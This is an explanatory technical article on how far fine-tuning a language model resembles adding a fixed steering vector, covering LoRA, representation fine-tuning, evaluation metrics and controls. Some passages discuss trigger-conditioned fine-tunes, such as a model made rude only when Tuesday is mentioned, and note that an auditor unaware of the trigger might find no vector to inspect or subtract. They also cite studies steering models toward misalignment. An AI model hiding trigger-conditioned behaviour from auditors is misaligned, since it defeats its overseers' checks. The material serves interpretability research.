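# How far fine-tuning is equivalent to adding steering vectors

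## Fine-tuning, the residual stream and steering vectors

Fine-tuning means further training a language model that has already learned from a very large body of text. A developer collects a smaller set of examples, such as medical dialogues or answers in a certain tone, and adjusts the model's weights (the numbers, billions in a large model, that determine what it computes) until its output resembles the examples. Activation steering leaves the weights unchanged and adds a vector (a list of numbers) to the model's intermediate results each time the model runs. The two techniques were developed separately, but since 2025 several research groups have found fine-tuned models that behave much as if fine-tuning had only added a vector.

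Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, on multiple-choice scenarios in which the riskier option was always the right answer, though the data never labelled any option as risky. Afterwards the model also chose gambles in new scenarios, and it answered questions about itself as a risk-taker would. One question is whether adding a single vector, a list of a few thousand numbers, at one layer of the original model could have had the same effect. Another is whether the fine-tuning did little more than add such a vector. Even if a vector reproduces the behaviour, the fine-tuned model may work differently inside, since different mechanisms can lead to the same answers.

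### Inside a transformer layer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual picture of what happens next. Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream, that passes through every layer. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result to it, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original token vector and everything the earlier layers have added. The vector is hundreds of numbers long in small models and can reach tens of thousands in large ones.

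Each layer adds to the stream twice, first through attention and then through a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention moves information between tokens. Each attention head computes how relevant every earlier position is to the current one, gathers information from those positions in proportion to their relevance, and adds it to the current token's stream. In "Anna put the keys in her bag", attention can bring information about Anna to the position of "her". The MLP works on each token separately. It expands the token's vector into a larger set of intermediate values, applies a nonlinear function, and adds the output to the same token's stream. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores give the probabilities of the next token.

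Layers only add to the residual stream, so whatever enters it stays there until a later layer cancels it, as Elhage and colleagues point out. A vector that a researcher adds at layer 20 therefore reaches all later layers in the same way as layer 20's own output. However, each layer rescales the stream before using it, so the effect of an added vector also depends on how large the rest of the stream is.

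### What fine-tuning changes

Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the model. Training computes the probability that the model gives to each next token in an example and adjusts the weights in small steps to raise it. The resulting change has as many numbers as the model has weights, 175 billion for GPT-3, and each new task needs its own full copy of the model.

*LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation to reduce that burden. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a correction to selected weight matrices, each correction being the product of two thin matrices. The inner dimension of the product is its rank, and a low-rank correction can write in only a few directions. Hu and colleagues guessed that a task requires only a low-rank change to the weights. In their tests on GPT-3, a rank of one or two was enough, compared with a full rank of 12,288. At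 rank 4, with corrections to only two kinds of attention matrix, the file for one task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. LoRA did as well as full fine-tuning or better on the models they tried. A developer can merge the trained correction into the original weights, and the model then runs like any other.

Both methods change weights, which multiply the incoming vector, so what an altered matrix adds to the residual stream depends on that vector. Fine-tuning can therefore push different tokens in different directions and by different amounts. The activation shift measures this push as the fine-tuned model's activation minus the base model's, at the same layer and token of the same text. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats the shift as an ideal target for steering, because adding it to the base model's activation gives the fine-tuned model's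 activation by definition. A separate vector for every token of every text can imitate any fine-tune. The claim that needs testing is that the shifts are similar enough for one vector to replace them all.

### Steering vectors and their strength

Steering adds a vector *v*, multiplied by a strength α, to the residual stream *h* at a chosen layer, which changes *h* to *h* + α*v*. A negative α steers in the opposite direction. The vector is the same for every prompt. Someone who steers a model also chooses whether to add the vector at every token, only at tokens after the user's prompt, or only at the last token before the answer.

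*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) reports the average probability that Llama 2 13B Chat assigned to the answer showing a given behaviour, over 50 test questions. For corrigibility (here, willingness to accept changes by the model's developers), the probability was 0.57 without steering, 0.83 with the vector added and 0.45 with the vector subtracted. Adding the sycophancy vector slightly lowered the probability of the sycophantic answer, from 0.63 to 0.60, although it was meant to raise it.

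Steering strengths from different papers are not directly comparable. *Steering Awareness* (2025) keeps each vector at whatever length the extraction produced, so the size of the push at α = 2 depends on the vector's length. Too large a push also ruins the text. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, measured this in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B. As the strength grows from zero, the preference for the target concept first rises almost linearly, then levels off. The ability to write coherent text that fits the task peaks near zero strength and declines in both directions. They found curves of much the same shape when they scaled a LoRA correction or a direct weight change instead of a vector. This is only weak evidence that the methods are equivalent, since quite different disturbances could degrade a model in the same way.

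### Three ways to obtain a vector

A contrast vector can be computed from a single model. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) ran GPT-2-XL on the prompts "Love" and "Hate" and subtracted one set of activations from the other. When they added the difference while the model continued a sentence that began "I hate you because", the continuation turned affectionate. A vector from a single pair of prompts is noisy, so Panickssery and colleagues averaged over hundreds of pairs. Each pair was one multiple-choice question with two different answer letters at the end, and they took the activations at the letter. *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026) gives what is now the standard recipe, which is to take the mean activation over the answer tokens of responses that show the behaviour and subtract the same mean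 for responses that do not. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that the groups of examples, the token positions and the rule for normalising the vector together determine its direction.

To compute a model-difference vector, one runs a fine-tuned model and its base on the same texts and averages the activation shift at a given layer. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) applies this kind of averaging to a narrow fine-tune, using many prompts to get one vector per layer. It then scales the vectors and adds them to a target model to test whether broad misbehaviour follows. However, averaging yields a vector even when the individual shifts don't resemble one another.

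To train a steering vector, researchers freeze the model's weights, start with a random vector, and use gradient descent to adjust it to lower the same kind of loss that fine-tuning would lower. Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, did this with the smallest GPT-2, whose residual stream is 768 numbers wide. They trained one vector per sentence to make the model output exactly that sentence. This worked almost without error at the middle layers for sequences of up to 128 tokens, but mostly failed at the input embedding and at the very end of the network. Later work trains vectors for whole skills; *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) studies some that improve mathematical reasoning.

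These procedures can give different vectors for the same behaviour in the same model. Some of the tasks in Wang and colleagues' study concern a real city or a mathematical function that the training data mention only by a codename, such as "City 12345" for London. The obvious contrast vector, the mean activation on the real name minus the activation on the codename, works at early layers, and the trained vector also works. But the cosine similarity of the two (1 when vectors point the same way, 0 when their directions are unrelated) was very low, and training again from a different random seed produced a vector that bore little resemblance to the first trained one. Subramani and colleagues found more agreement between training runs. Eight runs for one sentence gave vectors that lay close together compared with those for other sentences, and the average of the eight still produced the sentence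 almost perfectly. This is probably because fewer vectors can produce an exact string of words than can convey a concept.

A risk-taking fine-tune may simply add a vector even if its activation shift points away from a contrast vector for risk-taking, because the vector it adds may be a different one. If a trained vector matches the fine-tuned model's scores, a fixed addition is enough to produce the behaviour, but the fine-tune may still work another way. Of the three vectors, only the model-difference vector comes from the fine-tuned model itself.

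### Where the idea of equivalence came from

An early hint came from training only a model's biases, the constants that its layers add to their outputs whatever the input. As Xu and colleagues observe, adding a steering vector to a layer's output is the same operation as changing its bias. In *BitFit*, Ben-Zaken, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2021) trained only the biases of BERT, an older language model, and the small classifier on top of it. The biases make up less than 0.1% of the parameters. On a standard set of language-understanding tasks, the smaller version of BERT averaged 82.4, compared with 82.3 for full fine-tuning and 62.1 for training only the classifier. Ben-Zaken and colleagues took this as support for the view that fine-tuning mostly brings out knowledge the model already has.

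Two other results in the paper qualify this conclusion. Training an equal number of randomly chosen parameters reached 78.5, so much of the gain on these tasks could be had by training a few parameters, whichever ones were chosen. On a question-answering dataset, full fine-tuning did better than BitFit once there was enough training data. BitFit also changes constants at many points in every layer, including some inside attention, which is much more than adding one vector to the residual stream.

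Turner and colleagues described their steering vectors as "virtual bias terms", but they did not connect them with what fine-tuning does. Their table of earlier methods has an entry for weight differences after fine-tuning but "N/A" for activation differences after fine-tuning. Panickssery and colleagues treated steering and fine-tuning as two tools that could be combined. Adding the steering vector to an already fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat pushed the behaviour further in three of seven cases. The vector meant to increase refusal reduced it. The effect of fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions about sycophancy did not carry over to open-ended answers, but the effect of steering did. Steering and fine-tuning do not look like the same operation in these results, although the experiment was not designed to test whether they are.

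*ReFT* (2024) introduces representation fine-tuning, which keeps the model frozen and trains small functions that edit its activations. The method uses 15 to 65 times fewer parameters than LoRA and often scores better. The paper presents activation addition as a special case of these edits. But a ReFT edit can vary with the activation it acts on, so the method's success does not show that adding a constant vector would be enough.

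In 2025, Wang and colleagues made the comparison in the other direction, starting from the fine-tuned model and examining what a LoRA correction added to its activations. The additions lay almost entirely along one direction, both on training prompts and on an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Two later papers make related claims about quite different kinds of training. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that when a student model picks up a trait from a teacher's number sequences, which never mention the trait, fine-tuning installs a direction in the student that closely matches the teacher's steering vector. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) extends the idea to image generators after reinforcement learning, using vectors that change with the stage of image generation but not with the prompt.

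### Why the answer matters

A weight change is harder to inspect than a steering vector. Even the compact LoRA file for GPT-3 holds 35 megabytes of numbers whose effect depends on the input, whereas a vector in that model's residual stream has 12,288 numbers and one fixed effect. Multiplying the vector by the unembedding matrix shows which words it makes more likely. For a version of Gemma trained to avoid risk, Wang and colleagues found words for caution and reduction in several languages, along with the unrelated word "clarinet". For the city and function tasks, the words made no sense. Researchers can also monitor a running model by measuring how far its activations lie along the vector, or subtract the vector to try to undo the training.

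All of this depends on fine-tuning shifting the activations in the same way on every input. If a developer fine-tunes a model to be reckless only after a certain phrase, its average activation shift on ordinary text could be close to zero, and an auditor who did not know the phrase might find no vector to interpret or subtract.

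## What it means for a vector to be equivalent to fine-tuning

In one sense every fine-tune is steering, since a separate vector for every token can imitate it. If each vector is the exact shift that fine-tuning causes in the last layer's activations, the steered model gives the same next-token probabilities as the fine-tuned one, provided that fine-tuning left the unembedding unchanged. Adila and colleagues call this per-input update the oracle. Computing it requires running the fine-tuned model on each text. The vectors for one text don't help with the next, so the number of vectors grows with the amount of text. A thousand texts of 500 tokens each need 500,000 vectors, or about two billion numbers in a model whose residual stream is 4,096 numbers wide.

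The substantive claim is that one vector can replace all of these. Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, show what that requires. They multiply a LoRA correction by a strength *s* and approximate the activation on input *x*, for small *s*, as

*h*′(*x*, *s*) ≈ *h*(*x*) + *s* · *d*(*x*),

where *d*(*x*) is the rate at which the activation changes as *s* rises from zero. This would be ordinary steering if *d*(*x*) did not depend on the input. To get a fixed vector, they replace *d*(*x*) with its average over a dataset, which is the constant with the smallest squared error. Their bound on that error grows with the spread of the inputs and with how quickly *d* changes from one input to another. Whether the error is small for a given fine-tune is something that only measurement can settle.

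### Four claims

Researchers who call a vector equivalent to a fine-tune may mean any of four things:

1. Equal scores: the steered base model does as well as the fine-tuned model on the task that the training targeted.
2. Equal behaviour: the two models also act alike on other inputs, side effects included.
3. Equal internal change: the fine-tuned model's own activation shift is close to the vector, whatever the input.
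4. Reversal: removing the vector from the fine-tuned model undoes the behaviour.

Adding a vector to the base model is enough to test for equal scores or equal behaviour. Showing equal internal change requires examining the fine-tuned model's activations, and showing reversal requires intervening on them.

A steering vector can match a fine-tuned model on one measure and still behave differently on others. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, studied "caving", in which a model gives a wrong answer because the prompt hints at it. An instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B caved on 78% of 120 test prompts, compared with 18% for the base model. They computed the model-difference vector at layer 12, at the point where the answer begins, and added it to the base model, which then caved on 87% of the prompts. The vector therefore reproduced the tuning's full effect on the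 caving rate. Without any hint, however, the steered model answered only 40% of the questions correctly, compared with 79% for the tuned model. Caving was a side effect of the tuning, not its purpose, but a match on any single measure can be misleading in the same way.

A vector can also match a fine-tuned model's behaviour without reproducing its internal change. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* fitted vectors to make a base image generator's output match that of a version tuned to render text correctly. Raters comparing images from the steered and tuned models preferred each half the time. But the vectors' effect depended little on the average activation shift between the base and tuned models. With the component along that shift removed, the vectors still produced 96% of their original gain.

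Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, explain how different vectors can have the same effect. Adding a small vector *v* changes the model's output scores by approximately *Jv*, where *J* is the matrix of derivatives of the scores with respect to the activation. If *Jv*₀ = 0 for another vector *v*₀, then adding any multiple of *v*₀ to *v* leaves its effect unchanged. Since *J* differs from prompt to prompt, few directions will have exactly zero effect on all prompts, but a negligible effect is enough. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found a negligible difference between the text produced with two sentiment vectors whose cosine similarity was −0.54. However, this test compares the vectors with each other, so two vectors that each had very little effect would also pass. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026)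 reports that different training methods can also learn different directions. When rank-1 LoRA and ReFT were trained on the same tasks, the average absolute cosine similarity between their directions was between 0.01 and 0.14.

A steering vector can also differ in length from the natural change in activations. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) steered Llama towards translating English into Spanish. Their vector was 26 times as long as the typical change in activations when the prompt's jumbled examples were replaced with correct ones. When scaled down to that typical length, it had almost no effect. They compared prompts and did no fine-tuning, but a steering vector's length can also be compared with the length of the activation shift that fine-tuning produces.

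Subtracting a vector *v* after some layer would restore the base model if fine-tuning had altered only the weights up to that layer and the resulting shift were exactly *v* at every token of every text. Real shifts are at best close to *v*, and the remainder may be enough to produce the behaviour by itself. *Reversion, Retention, and Semantic Intervention* (Liao, Bao and Cao, 2026) reports this kind of redundancy in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Fine-tuning raised CLIP's accuracy at recognising chart patterns from 13.6% to 98.5%. Accuracy was 82.2% with only the updates to certain attention weights, so those updates were an effective part of what the model had learned. Yet undoing only those updates left accuracy at 98.5%, because the updates to the MLPs could produce nearly all of the improvement without them.

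A shift in the residual stream can be redundant in the same way as these weight updates. If a researcher removes a direction at one layer, later layers may write it back, so *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) removes it at all 80 layers of its model. *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that deleting a single direction does not test whether a model needs the information, because other directions may carry it too. In an extreme case involving sycophantic prompts, *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) reports a set of eight directions with a sufficiency of 0.98 for one form of sycophancy. The necessity it found for that form was at most 0.008, where 1 is the effect of wiping out the whole layer.

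### Recovered share and what it hides

The usual measure of equal scores is the recovered share, the steered model's gain over the base model divided by the fine-tuned model's gain:

recovered share = (steered − base) / (fine-tuned − base).

If the base model scores 30, the fine-tuned model 80 and the steered model 75, the vector recovers 45 of the 50 points that fine-tuning added, so the recovered share is 90%. Dividing 75 by 80 would give 94%, but it would also give 38% for a vector with no effect, because the base model already scores 30. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model to write insecure code and then asked it about the code it writes. They counted 85% of the fine-tuned model's answers as self-aware, and 87% of the answers from the original model with a trained vector. The scores are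 close, but the recovered share can't be calculated because the comparison leaves out the original model without the vector.

The recovered share is also unstable when fine-tuning raises the score only slightly. If the base score is 30, the fine-tuned score 34 and the steered score 33, the recovered share is 75%, but a one-point error in the steered score changes it to 50% or 100%. The share can also exceed 100%, since a steered model can score higher than the fine-tuned one.

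Even when the recovered share is perfect, the two models may succeed on different questions. If each answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and they never miss the same one, then one is right and the other wrong on 40 questions. If their errors were independent, this would happen on about 32. In the example with scores of 80 and 75, it could happen on as few as 5 questions or as many as 45.

Item-by-item agreement fills this gap. One way to measure it is to take the questions that the base model gets wrong and the fine-tuned model gets right, and find the share that the steered model also gets right. For the image generator tuned to render text, the share was 75.3%, while the tuned model itself, starting from different random noise, solved only 71.6% of the same items. On a test of composing several objects, the figures were 91.4% for steering and 93.3% for the tuned model's second attempt.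 Any model that samples its output gives somewhat different results from run to run, so the tuned model's agreement between its own runs is the level one can expect a vector to reach.

### Controls

A matching score means little if almost any disturbance would have produced it, so the first control is a random vector of the same length. In Gupta and colleagues' experiment, the random vector left the rate of caving unchanged at 18%. But random vectors sometimes do change behaviour. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) took a direction associated with emergent misalignment (the broad harmful behaviour that can follow fine-tuning on narrow harmful data) and added it to a different version of Qwen 2.5 32B. The steered model gave misaligned answers 2.83% of the time. Random directions gave about 1.1%, so more than a third of the raw effect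 was not specific to the direction.

Outperforming a random vector can also be too weak a test. When Shih and colleagues steered Qwen to put verbs into the past tense, the intended vector produced 54% of their reference effect and a random one 18%. But three other meaningful directions, including the vector for a different task, produced between 61% and 67%. A fair comparison therefore includes at least one vector built in the same way for a different behaviour.

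A vector should also be compared with a short prompt. If a sentence or two of instructions gives the same gain, the behaviour was already easy to elicit, and the vector's success is weak evidence about what fine-tuning did. On prompts where a tuned model caves, Gupta and colleagues raised the base model's caving from 22% to 69% by placing eight turns of ordinary dialogue before the question. But in the image generators, adding a fixed phrase to the end of every prompt achieved less than 30% of what the vectors did.

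Steering requires choosing a layer and a strength as well as a vector, and a researcher who uses the test questions to make these choices will overstate the result. Shih and colleagues made them on separate data and then tested on 64 new prompts. Gupta and colleagues also computed and tested the vector on separate items, but 45 of their 120 test items repeated a question from the half used to compute the vector, with a different kind of hint. To support a claim of equal behaviour, held-out inputs should also include kinds of task not covered in training.

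Finally, researchers should check that the steered model still writes sensible text. Drake and Eberstadt count an answer as misaligned only if it is also coherent, and they divide by the number of all answers, so a vector that reduces the model to gibberish gets a lower score. When they repeated an earlier fine-tuning experiment on insecure code, 6.6% of the coherent answers were misaligned, but only 4.8% of all answers were both coherent and misaligned. If steering produces more gibberish than fine-tuning does, dividing by coherent answers alone will make the vector look more effective than it is.

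### The Tuesday example

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a polite model to be rude only when the user mentions Tuesday. A judge scores the rudeness of each response from 0 to 10 on a test set of 100 prompts, 10 of which mention Tuesday. The base model scores 0 on every prompt. The fine-tuned model scores 10 on the Tuesday prompts and 0 on the others, so its average is 1. A researcher then finds a vector that makes the base model slightly rude, scoring 1 on every prompt. The averages are equal, so the recovered share is 100%.

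The two models' scores differ on every prompt, by 9 points when the user mentions Tuesday and by 1 point otherwise, so someone who used both could tell them apart. Their averages match only because of how many Tuesday prompts the test set contains. With 20 instead of 10, the fine-tuned model would average 2 and the recovered share would be 50%. Comparing the models prompt by prompt would reveal the difference, but a comparison with a random vector, a coherence check, or a test on new prompts with the same proportion of Tuesdays would not.

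Suppose fine-tuning shifts the activations by *u* on Tuesday prompts and by zero on the rest. The average shift is 0.1*u*. If a vector's effect on rudeness is proportional to its length, this average is the researcher's vector. It produces the right average rudeness, but it doesn't equal the actual shift on any prompt. The shift's constant share, which is the fraction of its mean squared length that the average accounts for, is 10%.

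Whether removing the vector reverses the behaviour depends on how it is removed. Subtracting 0.1*u* from the fine-tuned model leaves 0.9*u* on Tuesday prompts, so the model stays very rude on them. It also pushes the model away from rudeness on all other prompts, where nothing needed correcting. Ablating the direction of *u* instead removes however much of that direction is present on each prompt. On Tuesday prompts this removes the whole shift, which should remove the rudeness too. But it also removes any component along *u* that the base model already had, which the model may need to write dialogue for an unpleasant character. Ablation can therefore succeed even if fine-tuning never added a fixed vector.

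Contrary to the example's assumption, a fixed vector can have different effects on different prompts, because later layers process it together with the rest of the residual stream. Wang and colleagues trained a fixed vector that made a model choose risky options when a trigger was present and safe ones when it was absent, at least on prompts like those in the training data.

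## What fixed vectors, representation fine-tuning and weight updates can each express

Unlike steering with a fixed vector, fine-tuning lets the activation shift vary with the input, and some methods allow much more variation than others. Each method's formula determines the range of shifts it can produce, but not which of those shifts training will produce. Even if a method can shift each token's activation differently, training may still produce a similar shift for all of them.

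### From a changed bias to a full weight update

Most of a transformer's weights are in linear layers, which turn an input *h* into *Wh* + *c*, where *W* is a matrix of weights and *c* is the bias. Adding a steering vector *v* to the output gives *Wh* + (*c* + *v*), which is the same as changing the bias from *c* to *c* + *v*. A bias applies at every token, so the two are equivalent only if the vector is also added at every token. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, train vectors that they add to only a few tokens of the prompt, which no change of bias could reproduce.

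Changing the weights from *W* to *W* + Δ*W* shifts the output by Δ*W* *h*, which depends on the input. In a rank-1 LoRA, Δ*W* is the product of a column *b* and a row *a*ᵀ, so the shift is

*b*(*a*ᵀ*h*).

The factor *a*ᵀ*h* is a single number, the sum of the pairwise products of the entries of *a* and *h*. The LoRA therefore always pushes along *b*, and the input determines how far and whether forwards or backwards. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* describes this kind of update as a steering vector with an input-dependent weight.

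For any single input *h*, a rank-1 weight change can shift the output by any vector *d*. One such change is Δ*W* = *d* *h*ᵀ/‖*h*‖², where ‖*h*‖ is the length of *h*. Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, start from changes of this form, which reproduce an instruction's effect exactly but must be recomputed for every token. Low rank limits the possible shifts only when the same change has to work for many inputs.

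A LoRA of rank *r* sums *r* such terms, *b*₁(*a*₁ᵀ*h*) + … + *b*ᵣ(*a*ᵣᵀ*h*), so the shift can vary in direction as well as length, but it is always a combination of the vectors *b*₁, …, *b*ᵣ. A full update of the matrix can make the shift any linear function of the input.

Representation fine-tuning doesn't need a weight matrix to modify, and the residual stream has none. LoReFT, the main version in *ReFT*, replaces an activation *h* in the stream with

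*h* + *R*ᵀ(*Wh* + *b* − *Rh*).

Here *W* and *b* are learned, and are unrelated to the weight matrix and the LoRA column above. *R* has *r* rows, each of length one and perpendicular to the others, so *Rh* lists the activation's coordinates along those rows. *Wh* + *b* gives the new values for these coordinates, and the bracket is the difference between new and old. *R*ᵀ converts that difference back into a vector the same size as *h*. The rest of the activation stays the same.

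If *W* = *R*, then *Wh* and *Rh* cancel, and the edit becomes *h* + *R*ᵀ*b*, which is ordinary steering with the fixed vector *R*ᵀ*b*. If *W* and *b* are both zero, the edit becomes *h* − *R*ᵀ*Rh*, which removes the component of *h* along the directions in *R*.

| Change | Activation shift | Numbers to train at width 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed vector | *v* | 4,096 |
| Rank-1 LoRA | *b*(*a*ᵀ*h*) | 8,192 |
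| Rank-*r* LoRA | *b*₁(*a*₁ᵀ*h*) + … + *b*ᵣ(*a*ᵣᵀ*h*) | 8,192 × *r* |
| LoReFT of rank *r* | *R*ᵀ(*Wh* + *b* − *Rh*) | 8,193 × *r* |
| Full update of one square matrix | Δ*W* *h* | 16,777,216 |

Two methods that can express the same edits can still perform differently. *ReFT* also tests a simpler edit, *h* + *W*₂ᵀ(*W*₁*h* + *b*), which drops LoReFT's requirement that the rows be perpendicular and amounts to a LoRA applied directly to the stream. Any edit of this form can be rewritten as a LoReFT edit of the same rank by picking perpendicular rows that span the same directions, but the simpler version scored slightly but consistently worse on commonsense questions. The gap presumably comes from how training proceeds, since both versions can express the same edits.

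Adding a fixed vector *v* to two activations can't move them closer together or further apart at the layer where it is added, because (*h*₁ + *v*) − (*h*₂ + *v*) = *h*₁ − *h*₂. Later layers may still respond to the two shifted activations differently. *Overcoming Limitations of Steering Vectors with Low-Rank Representation Steering* gives a small artificial classification task in which adding the same vector to every activation isn't enough, and a shift that depends linearly on the activation does better.

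A LoRA can't act as a fixed vector on every conceivable input, because its shift for −*h* is always the opposite of its shift for *h*. But it can come very close on the inputs that a model actually receives.

### A worked example and the constant share

Suppose that activations have only two numbers and the inputs are (10, 1), (10, −1) and (10, 0), so the first number is large and constant and only the second varies. A rank-1 LoRA with *a* = (0.1, 0.02) multiplies *b* by 0.1 × 10 + 0.02 × 1 = 1.02 on the first input, by 0.98 on the second and by 1.00 on the third. Replacing this LoRA with the fixed vector *b* would cause an error of at most 2% of *b*.

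With *a* = (0, 1), the multipliers are 1, −1 and 0. The average shift is zero, so a model-difference vector would be zero even though the LoRA moves two of the three activations. With *a* = (0.1, 1), the multipliers are 2, 0 and 1. The average shift is *b*, but only the third activation shifts by that amount.

Every shift in this example lies along *b*, whatever *a* is. Finding that a fine-tune shifts activations along a single direction is therefore not evidence that it adds a fixed vector.

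The constant share measures the difference. Let *d*₁, …, *d*ₙ be the shifts on *n* inputs and let *d̄* be their average. Each shift is the average plus a deviation, *d̄* + (*d*ᵢ − *d̄*), so its squared length is

‖*d*ᵢ‖² = ‖*d̄*‖² + 2 *d̄* · (*d*ᵢ − *d̄*) + ‖*d*ᵢ − *d̄*‖².

The deviations add up to zero, so the middle term disappears when one averages over the inputs:

average of ‖*d*ᵢ‖² = ‖*d̄*‖² + average of ‖*d*ᵢ − *d̄*‖².

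The constant share is the first term on the right divided by the left-hand side. The rest of the left-hand side is the squared error of the best fixed vector, because no constant has a smaller squared error than the average. For a rank-1 LoRA, the length of *b* cancels, so the constant share is the square of the average multiplier divided by the average squared multiplier. With *a* = (0.1, 0.02), this is 1² divided by (1.0404 + 0.9604 + 1)/3, or 99.97%. It falls to 1² divided by 5/3, or 60%, with *a* = (0.1, 1), and to 0% with *a* = (0, 1).

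Using too few inputs inflates the constant share. If the shifts are independent and have a true average of zero, their measured average will still not be exactly zero, and the constant share will be about 1/*n*. Ten texts with one shift each would give about 10% even with no constant part.

Even if the constant share is high, meaning that a fixed vector is close to the shifts in squared distance, adding that vector may not reproduce the tuned model's behaviour. In the six image generators that *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* examines, adding the average shifts recovered between 12% and 79% of the gain in reward. For one model tuned on human preferences, the average shift had nearly the right direction but was too short. Adding it raised the reward by 0.95, compared with 1.56 for the tuned model. Stretching it to the length of vectors fitted to the tuned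 model's output brought the gain to 1.23.

Mazzawi and colleagues report a similar range of results when they replace the token-by-token effects of an instruction with fixed changes. They combine the average vector with the matrix that best fits the individual weight changes. With these fixed changes, Gemma 3 1B was as accurate at adding and multiplying lists of numbers as it was with the instruction in the prompt. However, its accuracy at naming a country's capital was 47.6%, compared with 79.0% with the instruction.

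### Nearly constant activations in real models

The example depends on a large, constant input coordinate, and real activations have something similar. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) averages the activations for each type of token and measures how far these averages lie from their common centre. In GPT-2, the distance from zero to the centre grows from 35 to 379 through the layers. The averages typically lie about 0.8 times that distance from the centre in the early and middle layers, but only 0.3 times at the last layer. In the deeper layers of Gemma 2, this ratio is 0.6 to 0.7.

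The constant-share formula, applied to these averages, gives a share of at most 1/(1 + 0.8²), or about 61%, for a typical distance of 0.8, and at most 92% for a distance of 0.3. The share is lower for individual activations, which vary more than averages do. But a rank-1 LoRA acts almost like a fixed vector whenever *a*ᵀ*h* is nearly constant, even if *h* as a whole varies. The variation is spread over hundreds or thousands of directions, and *a* may point along the common centre, where activations may differ much less.

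*The Curse and Blessing of Mean Bias in FP4-Quantized LLM Training* (2026) provides some support for this. In both a shallow and a deep layer, most tokens' activations had a component of the same sign along the average direction. A LoRA with *a* in that direction would push most tokens the same way, though not necessarily by the same amount. However, LoRA corrections rarely act on the raw residual stream. Some matrices receive it after rescaling, and others receive different inputs, such as the MLP's intermediate values.

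In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that transformers also produce a few activation values that are up to 100,000 times as large as others and stay largely the same whatever the input. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that at the tokens where these values occur, the direction of the whole activation is also nearly the same across inputs. In Llama 2 7B, Sun and colleagues found them only at the starting token and at the first full stop or line break. A LoRA that responded mainly to these values would therefore resemble a vector added at one or two tokens rather than at every token.

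Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, build a LoRA-like weight change directly from a steering vector. They measure the average input *μ* of a weight matrix, then construct a rank-1 change whose column is the steering vector and whose row has a positive dot product with *μ*. For the average input, this change shifts the matrix's output in the direction of the steering vector. For individual inputs, the shift can be larger, smaller or in the opposite direction.

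The weight change often had a much stronger effect than steering. Perin and colleagues used the strongest setting of each method that kept the text coherent, and a judge scored the answers of Llama 3.1 8B for malice. The answers scored 63 with the weight change and 14 with steering. For sycophancy in Qwen 2.5 7B, both methods scored about 90. The weight change acts inside the attention blocks, so the gap in malice scores may be due as much to where it acts as to its dependence on the input.

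### Fine-tuning the MLP and steering around it

Adila and colleagues work out when a shift can imitate fine-tuning inside an MLP. Llama, Gemma and Qwen all use a gated MLP, which computes

GLU(*h*) = *W*_d(φ(*W*_g*h*) ⊙ *W*_u*h*),

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The model computes two sets of intermediate values, *g* = *W*_g*h* and *u* = *W*_u*h*. It passes *g* through the nonlinear function φ and uses the result to scale *u* up or down. The down-projection *W*_d then converts the product, *m* = φ(*g*) ⊙ *u*, back to the width of the residual stream.

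Now add a small vector Δ*h* to the MLP's input. By the product rule of calculus, the output changes by approximately

*W*_d[φ′(*g*) ⊙ *u* ⊙ (*W*_gΔ*h*) + φ(*g*) ⊙ (*W*_uΔ*h*)].

If one instead leaves the input alone and changes the three weight matrices slightly, the output changes by approximately

(Δ*W*_d)*m* + *W*_d[φ′(*g*) ⊙ *u* ⊙ (Δ*W*_g*h*) + φ(*g*) ⊙ (Δ*W*_u*h*)].

The brackets have the same form, with Δ*W*_g*h* in place of *W*_gΔ*h* and Δ*W*_u*h* in place of *W*_uΔ*h*. The extra term, (Δ*W*_d)*m*, arises because the new down-projection converts the same intermediate values into a different output. Steering at the MLP's input has no matching term and could only reproduce this one through an input change that the original matrices turn into the right output. That change may be too large for the approximation to hold. Adding the shift to the MLP's output avoids this problem.

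Adila and colleagues steer after the whole block, once the model has added the MLP's output to the residual stream. In a small Llama 3.2 model, the MLP's output was only 40% to 70% as long as the block's full output, and the remainder came from attention and earlier layers. They conclude that steering the MLP's output alone would miss part of what fine-tuning does. This evidence is indirect because the percentages compare the lengths of the outputs, not the changes that fine-tuning made to them.

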